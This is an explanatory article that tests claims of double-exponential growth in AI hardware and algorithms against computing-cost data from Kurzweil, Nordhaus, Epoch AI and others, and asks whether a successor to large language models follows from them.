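# Double-exponential growth claims in AI hardware and algorithms, and the prospect of a successor to large language models

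## What does the double-exponential argument claim?

The double-exponential argument is a line of reasoning about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Its starting point is that computer chips get better by a compounding percentage every year, and that the methods for training AI systems on those chips do too. Its conclusion is that a better design will soon replace the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In full it has four steps:

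1. Hardware compounds: every year a chip does more calculations per second, or per dollar, by a roughly constant factor.
2. Algorithms compound: every year researchers need less calculation to train a system of a given ability.
3. The two trends multiply and reinforce each other, so growth is double exponential.
4. Therefore researchers will soon find a better architecture (the basic layout of a neural network) than the one large language models use.

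Few people make all four claims at once. Technology executives tend to claim that the gains multiply, and campaigners have claimed that growth is double-exponential. The head of OpenAI has bet on a new architecture without relying on either claim. People also use "double exponential" loosely to mean two exponentials running side by side.

### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

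A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) explained the word as "number keeps going up faster". The yearly increases do get larger, as when a quantity doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, but the doubling time stays the same. On a logarithmic plot, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line. Double-exponential growth keeps curving upwards on the same plot. Hyperbolic growth curves upwards even more sharply, and its formula reaches infinity on a finite date.

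| Growth | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | x(t) = x₀ · g^t, with g above 1 | ln 2 / ln g, the same every year |
| Double exponential | x(t) = A · B^(c^t), with B and c above 1 | shrinks by the factor c every year, never reaches zero |
| Hyperbolic | x(t) = K / (T − t) | (T − t) / 2, reaches zero at date T |

A hyperbolic quantity eight years from its date T doubles after four years, then after two more, then after one more, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within the eight years. No physical quantity can do that, so the formula has to fail before T.

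Multiplying two exponentials gives another exponential, not a double exponential, because g₁^t × g₂^t = (g₁g₂)^t, which is still a constant factor raised to the power t. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, both of which are published estimates, chip performance doubles every 21 months and algorithmic efficiency every 7.6 months. Together they give 4.47-fold growth a year, or about 1,800-fold in five years. The combined doubling time stays constant at 5.6 months, as it would for any ordinary exponential with that growth rate.

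In double-exponential growth, the exponent on the yearly growth factor also grows. If that exponent rises by 20% a year, a yearly factor of 4.47 becomes 4.47^1.2 (about 6.0) in the second year, then 8.6, 13.3 and 22.3. Total growth over the five years is about 69,000-fold, and the doubling time falls from 5.6 months to 2.7. Over ten years, ordinary exponential growth gives a 3.2 million-fold increase, while double-exponential growth gives roughly 76 million billion. Over two years the figures are 20 and 27, and nobody can measure algorithmic progress precisely enough to detect that difference. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the yearly gain from better software at around tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

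Adding exponentials with different growth rates produces a curve that bends upwards on a logarithmic plot for a while. For example, if 99% of a total grows 1.49-fold a year and the other 1% grows threefold, the total grows about 1.5-fold in the first year. After five years the fast part makes up a quarter of the total, and yearly growth has risen to 1.87-fold. After ten years the fast part makes up 92%, and yearly growth is 2.87-fold. Growth then approaches threefold but never exceeds it. Someone with data from only those ten years would see growth speed up every year, and could easily mistake a changeover from a slow technology to a fast one for a double exponential.

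### Training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, according to episode 37 of the podcast AXRP (2024), an interview with the forecaster Jaime Sevilla. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It grows faster than chips improve because companies also buy more chips and run them for longer. Sevilla said that progress in the inputs to AI "is exponential", with no second exponential on top.

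Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, including any fall due to better data. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the operations, it has a compute-equivalent gain of three. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method is equivalent to 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one. The argument multiplies growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. *75x more capable than the best human at AI research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the simplest version, in which training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold every year.

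The multiplication assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale, and some methods don't. Epoch AI's essay describes experiments from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The gain therefore rose about fourfold as compute rose thirtyfold, which is roughly compute to the power 0.4.

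Hardware and algorithms do reinforce each other, because the same algorithm yields a larger gain with more compute, but this does not produce a double exponential. If the gain grows as C^0.4, where C is training compute, effective compute grows as C^1.4, and an exponential raised to a fixed power is another exponential. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute becomes about 9.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute, at a constant rate. Because the gain depends on compute, part of what researchers record as algorithmic progress is growth in compute counted a second time. The experiments covered small training runs, and Epoch AI warns in its essay against relying heavily on one paper, but the same algebra applies to any fixed power.

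Testing the first two steps therefore requires long data series. For hardware, these are chip speeds and prices over many years. For algorithms, they are repeated measurements of the compute required to reach a fixed result, with the effects of data and scale separated out. Even with perfect data, a straight line on a logarithmic plot would show only exponential growth and would not support the double-exponential claim.

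### What the public statements assert

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave the executives' version of the argument in January 2026 on the technology podcast No Priors, in the episode *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative* (2026). "We're seeing five to 10x every single year," he said, according to a transcription by the blogger rob137. He then cited a ten-year gain of 100,000 to a million times for hardware alone, with algorithms as a further layer. The two figures do not match, because the ten-year gain works out to only 3.2 to 4 times a year, while five to ten times a year would compound to between about ten million and ten billion times over a decade. The figures could reflect acceleration, with a slower average over the decade and a faster pace now, but Huang did not draw that conclusion in the passage. He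 described a fast exponential with a second one stacked on it.

Multiplying these figures together also counts some gains twice. Huang repeated the ten-year figure to students at Stanford, and The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years* credits the gain to designing chips, networks, storage, software and compilers together. Because this "hardware" figure already includes software, it cannot simply be multiplied by a separate figure for software.

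Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now works at Microsoft, comes closer to the wording of the third step. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026), he writes that "all of the trends combine and reinforce each other" and forecasts that effective compute will grow another thousandfold by the end of 2028. He calls the trend "exponential", and his forecast doesn't require growth to speed up. Counting from the essay's date in April 2026, it requires steady growth of 12- to 13-fold a year. Suleyman writes that training compute for the largest models grew a trillionfold in about fifteen years, or 6.3-fold a year, and that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Together these historical rates give growth of about 18-fold a year, more than his forecast needs. His chip figures also show growth slowing, with the speed of Nvidia's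 leading chip rising 3.2-fold from 2020 to 2022 and 2.3-fold over the next two years. Two intervals are thin evidence, but they show that trends described as reinforcing each other need not produce a rising growth rate.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made the literal double-exponential claim in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk released in March 2023 by the Center for Humane Technology, which they founded. They placed most of AI on an exponential curve, then said that models' ability to generate their own training data "gets us into a double exponential curve". In the loop they described, a model produces examples, keeps those that raise its score on a test, trains on them and starts again. They added that an AI system had made a quarter of some code 2.5 times faster, and that OpenAI's speech-to-text program, Whisper, had opened up podcasts and videos as training material. They did not base the claim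 on multiplying gains in chips by gains in algorithms, and they did not predict a successor to the language model.

Their evidence is weaker than the mechanism they propose. Whisper increased the supply of text once, which raises the level of a growth curve but not its later growth rate. They also cited professional forecasters who predicted in 2021 that AI would reach 52% on a set of competition mathematics problems in four years. AI passed 50% in less than one. This shows that the forecasters underestimated the rate of progress, but they would have been just as surprised if they had underestimated a steady exponential.

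The feedback loop deserves to be taken seriously because feedback is the one thing that could make the growth rate itself rise. Let k be the growth rate of a technology x, so that dx/dt = k·x. If k is constant, growth is exponential. If every doubling of x adds the same amount to k, growth is double exponential. If k rises in proportion to x, growth is hyperbolic. If AI speeds up research only until the extra help runs out, k settles at a higher value and growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate. Harris and Raskin's claim that "AI makes stronger AI" is compatible with all of these cases except the one where k is constant throughout, so establishing double-exponential growth also requires showing how strong the feedback is.

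Measurements of the feedback's strength have begun to appear. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports an investigation by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI in research. This is evidence of acceleration but not yet of a double exponential, which would require the growth rate to keep rising rather than rise once. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

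### Language models and what could succeed them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. They compare the prediction with the token that follows, adjust the numbers slightly to make that token more likely, and repeat this across an enormous body of text. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

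Before 2017, the usual network for this was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It processes one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each token, small learned filters control how much of the memory to erase, add and pass on. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But everything the network retains from earlier tokens has to fit into that fixed memory, and training is slow because step 500 cannot begin until step 499 has finished.

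The transformer replaces the running memory with an operation called attention. For each token, it calculates a relevance score against every earlier token, then blends information from all of them in proportion to the scores. In the sentence "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", attention lets the network draw on "piano" when it processes "it". During training, the calculations for different tokens can run at the same time, so chips that do thousands of operations at once can process a long passage in parallel. Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attention as an RNN* that, once trained, transformers need a lot of computation to run and, unlike LSTMs, are hard to update efficiently as new tokens arrive. The work of comparing every token with every earlier one grows with the square of the text's length.

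"Successor" can mean three things. The mildest is a transformer with altered parts. Such changes are common. DeepSeek-V3 differs from GPT-2, a model almost six years older, in its variant of attention, how it marks the position of words, and its use of a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. A more demanding sense is a language model without attention at its core, such as a state-space model, which returns to a fixed-size memory in a form that trains quickly. Hybrids such as Jamba and Qwen3-Next sit between these two senses because they keep some attention layers and replace others. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* describes them as already in production. The most radical sense is a system that is not based on language modelling at all, which is what the researcher Yann LeCun, who calls large language models a dead end, has in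 mind.

On the mildest reading, the prediction of a successor has already come true many times, without any double exponential. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a more interesting prediction. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him betting that there is another architecture to find, "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". A reader's comment on Marcus's blog gives more of Altman's answer, in which he says he thinks models are finally smart enough to help with the search. He gave no date and did not derive the bet from growth rates. He also doesn't think the present design is finished. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that he regards betting against the scaling of language models as "quite misguided". His comparison fits a new network for language modelling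 better than it fits LeCun's programme, because the move from LSTMs to transformers changed the network but kept the task of predicting the next token.

Even a steep growth curve cannot establish this last step, because it measures compute and efficiency, while a new architecture has to be discovered. A thousandfold increase in effective compute might make possible the experiments that uncover one, or it might go into larger transformers and raise the standard that any rival has to beat. The relevant evidence is how rival designs perform against transformers at equal compute, including at the scale of commercial training runs, and whether past increases in compute led to new designs sooner.

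## Where did the idea come from, and has it fitted the history of computing?

The literal double-exponential claim predates today's AI companies. It comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer who works at Google and has long argued that computing improves at a rate that itself keeps rising. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology gives engineers better tools for building the next. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the idea into equations, fits a curve to a century of calculating machines, and predicts how much computing $1,000 will buy in particular years. One of those years was 2023, so we can now compare the forecast with real prices.

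### How the equations produce a double exponential

The model has two main quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and that better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), is an ordinary exponential. In Kurzweil's model, therefore, computers that help design better computers are not enough to produce a double exponential.

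The second exponential comes from money. Kurzweil adds that the resources society puts into computing, N, also grow exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to N multiplied by V:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W

Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of knowledge on the left. On the right is a quantity that rises exponentially at the rate c₄. With W₀ as the starting value, the solution is

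W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · (e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, and the doubling time shrinks by a factor of e^c₄ every year. If spending levels off, c₄ falls to zero and growth becomes exponential again. This acceleration lasts only as long as society keeps raising its spending on computing by a constant percentage. The mechanism is quite different from the loop Harris and Raskin described, in which models generate their own training data.

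The result depends on the assumption that computation turns into knowledge with no diminishing returns. In the model, doubling the world's knowledge doubles the pace of discovery, however much engineers already know. Doubling the budget doubles it again, whether ten laboratories or ten thousand are already working on the problem. Kurzweil regards this as conservative because innovations multiply one another, as when a faster circuit runs a better algorithm. That's a fair point about innovations people have already made, but it doesn't show how hard the next one is to find.

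Suppose knowledge grows in proportion to N · W^φ instead of N · W. The double exponential appears only when φ is exactly 1. If φ is even slightly below 1, W ends up growing as e^(c₄t/(1−φ)), which is a plain exponential. If φ is above 1, W reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil was aware of the danger on the upper side. He shows in the appendix that dW/dt = W^a reaches infinity in finite time for any a above 1, and he rejects this because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He then offers a second derivation that does without the growing budget:

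dW/dt = W + W ln W

Here the logarithm of W grows exponentially, apart from a constant, so W is again a double exponential. The additional term comes from an analogy with communication networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that the value of a network with n members is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks n log n is more realistic, since the internet doesn't become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. If he had used Metcalfe's rule for the growth of knowledge, he would have got dW/dt = W² and a singularity. So the second derivation depends on a guess about how useful networks are to their members and another that research works the same way, and the appendix gives no data for either.

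### The fitted curve

Kurzweil's evidence for the double exponential is a curve fitted to the price and speed of twentieth-century machines. With S as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the formula is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, and in 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4. The first term of the exponent grows 3.4-fold per century, so the growth rate of S does too.

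| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11 million billion (1.1 × 10^16) | 0.9 years |

In the text of *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil rounds these doubling times down to three years at the start of the twentieth century, two around 1950 and about one at the time of writing. He adds that the number of chips manufactured is also growing exponentially. That is true, but it increases the world's total computing power, not the amount a dollar buys, which is what the curve measures.

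The curve also fits poorly with the model meant to explain it. In the model, doubling times shrink at the same rate as spending grows. In the fitted curve they shrink by 1.2% a year, so spending on computing should have grown by only 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. Kurzweil puts the resources available for computing at about $1 trillion a year in 2005. At 1.2% annual growth, that implies spending of nearly $280 billion a year in 1900, when the industry made mechanical adding machines and punched-card tabulators. Actual spending must have grown much faster, so the growth rate of price-performance responded to it far more weakly than the model requires, as would happen if research spending had diminishing returns.

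### The forecast for 2023

Kurzweil chose 10^16 calculations per second as a milestone because he estimated that a functional simulation of the human brain would need about that many. He forecast that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023, that one cent would buy it around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049.

The 2023 forecast was nearly 300 times too high. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips sold in early 2023 averaged 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar, which works out to 3.5 × 10^13 sixteen-bit operations per second for $1,000.

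How wide the margin is depends on what counts as a calculation. Chips do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, and modern AI chips have special units that do nothing but multiply grids of numbers. Manufacturers also quote a higher speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. It matters as well whether the buyer chooses a data-centre chip or a much cheaper card made for video games. The LessWrong post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* and the comments under it contain enough prices and speeds for a comparison:

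| Hardware and way of counting | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip sold in early 2023, 16-bit | 3.5 × 10^13 | about 290-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 games card, general arithmetic | 5.2 × 10^13 | about 190-fold |
| AMD RX 7600 games card | 8.0 × 10^13 | about 130-fold |
| Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1.3 × 10^14 | about 80-fold |
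| RTX 4090, 8-bit grid multiplication, skipping zeros | 8.3 × 10^14 | about 12-fold |

The last row is the most generous to Kurzweil. His chart follows the best machine available, so a cheap games card is arguably a fairer comparison than the average data-centre purchase. But the row relies on a theoretical peak speed, low-precision numbers and a kind of calculation that suits only some programs. The early machines on his curve had no such advantages. Other corrections would make the result worse for him, because Epoch AI's prices exclude the server around the chip or card, and real programs rarely reach the speeds on a specification sheet. Adjusting for general inflation since 2005 changes the figures by less than a factor of two.

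The curve had already passed the RX 7600's value in 2016, so the card arrived about seven years later than the curve predicted. That isn't terrible for a forecast made in 2005, and the forecast was right that computing would get enormously cheaper. But the double exponential was supposed to improve on a plain exponential, and here it did worse. Starting from the curve's value for 2000 and doubling every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, gives 1.0 × 10^14 for 2023, which falls between the RX 7600 and the H100.

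Kurzweil's more recent figures also fall short of his 2005 curve. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when his 2005 book came out, after adjusting for inflation. He later gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, which is consistent with that gain, or 13.5 doublings, over roughly eighteen years. The 2005 curve implies a gain of about 220,000-fold over those years, twenty times as much. He now describes the long-run trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic plot, which means ordinary exponential growth. He also writes that we have "kept on schedule for the Singularity", his term for a merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045. That may be true, but hardware has not kept to the schedule his formula gave.

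In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, included in the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that price-performance had risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. He added that gains in software multiply this further. That is 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every 18 months on average. Compared with the 16 months he reports for the period since 2005, this suggests that growth has sped up slightly. But on the 2005 curve, the doubling time should have fallen from 31 months in 1939 to 11 months in 2023.

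### A defence of the curve

The LessWrong post makes the best case that growth is still double-exponential. It adds the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's chart and concludes that the trend has continued "essentially unabated" since 1900. The post estimates that the doubling time had fallen to 0.93 years by 2023 and that price-performance might improve about a thousandfold by 2030, compared with about tenfold under ordinary exponential growth. On this view, researchers who find doubling times of two or three years are looking at a single technology over a short period, and every technology slows down as it matures until the next one returns progress to the long-term trend.

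The card appears to fit because the chart covers such a large range. Between 1900 and 2023 the formula rises by 21 powers of ten, so a point that is a hundred times too low misses the line by less than a tenth of the chart's height. A hundredfold difference in price would still matter to someone planning to buy chips. The author acknowledges that the thousandfold figure is rough and that the trend might have ended in 2023.

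One commenter asked for a theoretical reason to expect a double exponential, and pointed out that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit has a minimum energy requirement. The author replied that the curve concerns price, and that chips could get much cheaper without getting much faster. That is possible in principle, since large margins and small production runs both leave room for prices to fall, but it hasn't happened fast enough so far. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the formula's value rises more than eightfold, while Epoch AI's average for AI chips rose 2.5-fold, so the shortfall on that measure grew from about 300-fold to over 1,000-fold.

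### Longer records and a break around the Second World War

Careful statistical work shows, however, that computing has not followed a plain exponential since the nineteenth century. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six historical series covering storage capacity, transmission speed, calculation speed and the cost of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The team kept only the record-breaking machines, so each series traces the best performance available at the time.

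Their main model describes performance y at time t as

log y(t) = (1/λ) · log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t)

Here α and β set the level and speed of progress, ε is random noise and λ sets the shape of the curve. Growth becomes exponential as λ approaches zero, is slower than exponential when λ is positive, and is hyperbolic when λ is negative, with λ = −1 giving the simple form K / (T − t). The model also allows for noise that persists from one record to the next. If a machine is unusually good for its year, the following record may well be too, and treating the two as independent evidence can make chance variation look like a change in the trend.

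λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount in all six series, so the team rejected the plain exponential for each. Their estimates of when the fitted curves would reach infinity were too imprecise to be useful.

Nagy and colleagues then compared this hyperbolic model with two others, using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each adjustable number in the formula. One was Kurzweil's double exponential, written as log y(t) = ζ + exp(η + θt) + ε(t). The other was two ordinary exponentials joined at a break point estimated from the data. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbolic model in five of the six series. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic model in four of the six and came third overall, though the differences were too small to settle the ranking.

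So Kurzweil was right that the growth rate of computing had risen over the long run. His double exponential, in which the growth rate keeps rising, was one of several curves that fitted the data. Two exponentials with a single change of growth rate between them fitted at least as well, and on that model the growth rate is no longer rising. The team also warned that a good fit to past data is a poor guide to prediction. Their data came from a database published in 2006, before graphics chips became the main hardware for AI.

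There is direct evidence of a break in the rate of progress for calculating machines. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, and expressed their power relative to a person calculating by hand. Progress was slow before the 1940s, at around 3% a year. The best estimate for the date of the break is 1944, although it cannot be distinguished from neighbouring years with these data. The cost of a computation fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980, and by 64% a year after 1980. These logarithmic rates correspond to doubling times of about 23 years before the break, 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and 1.1 years after 1980.

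Nordhaus's and Kurzweil's estimates differ greatly for the early 20th century. On Kurzweil's curve, price-performance rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, whereas at 3% a year it would rise a little over threefold. Nordhaus cautions that his figures from before 1945 may contain large errors, and some estimates for the same machine differ by a factor of three. Errors of that size can't explain the gap.

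Kurzweil's starting point looks like the larger problem. His formula has $1,000 buying one calculation every 28 hours in 1900. An adding machine that performed one addition every ten seconds would have had to cost $10 million to be such poor value, and no office would have bought one. "Calculation" may mean something more demanding than an addition in his data, though it would have to be a great deal more demanding. If the true figure for 1900 was higher, growth before the war was slower than on his curve, and the series has a sharp bend in the 1940s where he drew a smooth one. (Old charts of computing costs need checking in general. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical axis of a 2001 chart by Nordhaus seems to be out by about seven powers of ten. An error of that kind moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.)

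Growth after the war didn't accelerate smoothly either. Nordhaus found that improvement slowed to 22% a year in the 1970s, which he could not explain, and accelerated again from 1985. A double exponential has no slow decades, so it can at best describe the average trend. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost of computation is still falling rapidly, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. The measured history looks more like a switch from mechanical to electronic machines, followed by changes of pace, than a growth rate that rises by a steady percentage every year.

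### Objections and replies

Some of the earliest criticism came from Ilkka Tuomi, who in 2002 and 2003 disputed the claim that computing had followed exponential trends. Kurzweil replied by comparing a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, with one he had recently bought for $2,000, which ran a billion. If Tuomi were right, he wrote, these machines "never really existed", and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, points out that Tuomi had not said progress was linear. Tuomi used "exponential" in the strict sense, while Kurzweil used it loosely for very fast growth.

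Kurzweil's example cannot show whether growth was strictly double-exponential. If the MIT computer cost $3 million, price-performance rose about six million-fold in 36 years, an average doubling time of 1.6 years. Two data points give only an average, so the growth between them could have been steady, accelerating or full of interruptions.

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* also objects that the book's many logarithmic plots leave out technologies that did not follow the law. Some of the trends that Kurzweil did include did not hold. His 2005 book projected that processor clock speeds would keep rising exponentially until 2016, but Rieber reports that the trend ended in 2004, when heat and power limits led manufacturers to add more cores to each chip instead.

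Growth in memory capacity also slowed. The capacity of a standard memory chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Computations per dollar, the measure Kurzweil tends to rely on, were still rising exponentially when Rieber wrote. That measure is reasonable, since most buyers care about how much they can compute for their money. But a law about information technology in general should not depend on choosing the right measure afterwards.

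In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the absence of diminishing returns in Kurzweil's model. They argued that trends such as Moore's law are not laws of physics and can end. They also described a "complexity brake", in which the more scientists learn about something as intricate as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. In Kurzweil's model, this means that φ is below 1. They also doubted that software improves nearly as fast as hardware.

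Kurzweil answered that month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He compared technological progress to a gas, which obeys reliable laws even though its individual molecules move unpredictably. He argued that the brain's complexity has a limit because the genome that specifies it contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. On software, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with faster processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

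The planning problem is good evidence against the claim that software lags behind hardware, because the algorithms for solving it doubled in efficiency about once a year, faster than processors improved. But it is only one problem, and it does not rule out diminishing returns, because Kurzweil gave no figures for the research effort behind the gains. The speed-up would look the same if each doubling had needed twice as many researchers as the last.

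The forecaster Theodore Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that exponential growth in nature is usually the first part of an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard formula is x(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, and its relative growth rate is k(1 − x/M). At 1% of the ceiling, this rate is still 99% of its initial value. Early data can therefore look exponential without showing where the ceiling is.

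Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. His general answer to this kind of objection is that as one method nears its limit, investors put money into alternatives, and a new S-curve begins before the old one flattens. Vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. This is a sensible description of what happened, but three replacements are little evidence for a law, and nothing guarantees that the next one will arrive in time or improve faster than the last. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next, but AI companies still buy integrated circuits.

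The cascade is also the closest thing in Kurzweil's work to the fourth step of the double-exponential argument, in which a better architecture soon replaces the one behind large language models. But in his account, pressure for a replacement builds when the existing method can't improve much further, so rapid improvement in transformers would be a reason to expect their successor later.

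## How fast is AI hardware improving, and how long can total compute keep growing?

Progress in AI hardware can mean faster chips, more speed per dollar, or more total compute. Each year, Nvidia's chips have become about 60% faster and speed per dollar has risen by 40 to 50%, while the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold. Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending, so its future depends more on money, electricity and construction than on chip design.

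### Speed per chip

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiled the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre graphics chips (GPUs) from 2007 to 2025 and fitted exponential trends to them. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits, rose by 62% a year, doubling every 1.4 years. Launch prices rose by 15% a year, so speed per dollar rose by 41% a year.

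Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, grew more slowly than computing speed, at only 23% a year. A processor that calculates faster than its data arrive sometimes has to wait, so some programs gain much less than you would expect from the chip's specifications, though others gain more. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing speed. The index behind that estimate also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

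Nvidia's headline figure is much higher than 62%. "Huang's law", named after Jensen Huang, compares the top speed of each generation of chips at the lowest precision the chip supports. In the version Nvidia presented in 2024, speed rose from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 in 2024, a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the two figures are for different calculations. The P100's is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, so this accounts for a factor of four. The B200's figure also assumes that the chip can skip zeros, which accounts for another factor of two. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Part of that gain is a one-off jump from 2017, when Nvidia added special circuits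 for multiplying grids of numbers.

Shorter numbers speed up training when a model can tolerate them, but numbers can't keep getting shorter. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Halving its length twice more would leave a single bit, with two possible values, and would make chips at most about four times faster. At the rate Huang's law describes, that gain would cover about a year and a half of improvement. New formats also spread slowly, and Epoch AI found that earlier ones took three to four years to reach widespread use.

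### Speed per dollar

Performance per dollar spent is the more useful measure for a buyer. Epoch AI estimated it across 24 chips for each quarter from 2023 through 2025, dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

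Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled over the following year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. Epoch AI's data, weighted by spending on each chip, show the changeover quarter by quarter, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1.0.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Rise on the previous quarter | Blackwell's share of spending |
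|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 6% | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 25% | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 24% | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 22% | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 16% | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 2% | 79% |

The average rose because buyers switched from one generation of chips to the next. The two Blackwell chips in the data, the GB200 and GB300, score about 1.8 and 2.3, and these scores hardly change after launch. (Epoch AI uses a single price for each, so it would miss any later discounts.) Growth appears to speed up sharply until early 2025, but by the end of that year most buyers had switched, and the quarterly rise fell to 2%.

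Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will probably bring another spurt. But the long-run rate is rising only if successive spurts are getting larger or closer together, and the longer record doesn't suggest that they are. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is an improvement of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the average for 2023 to 2025.

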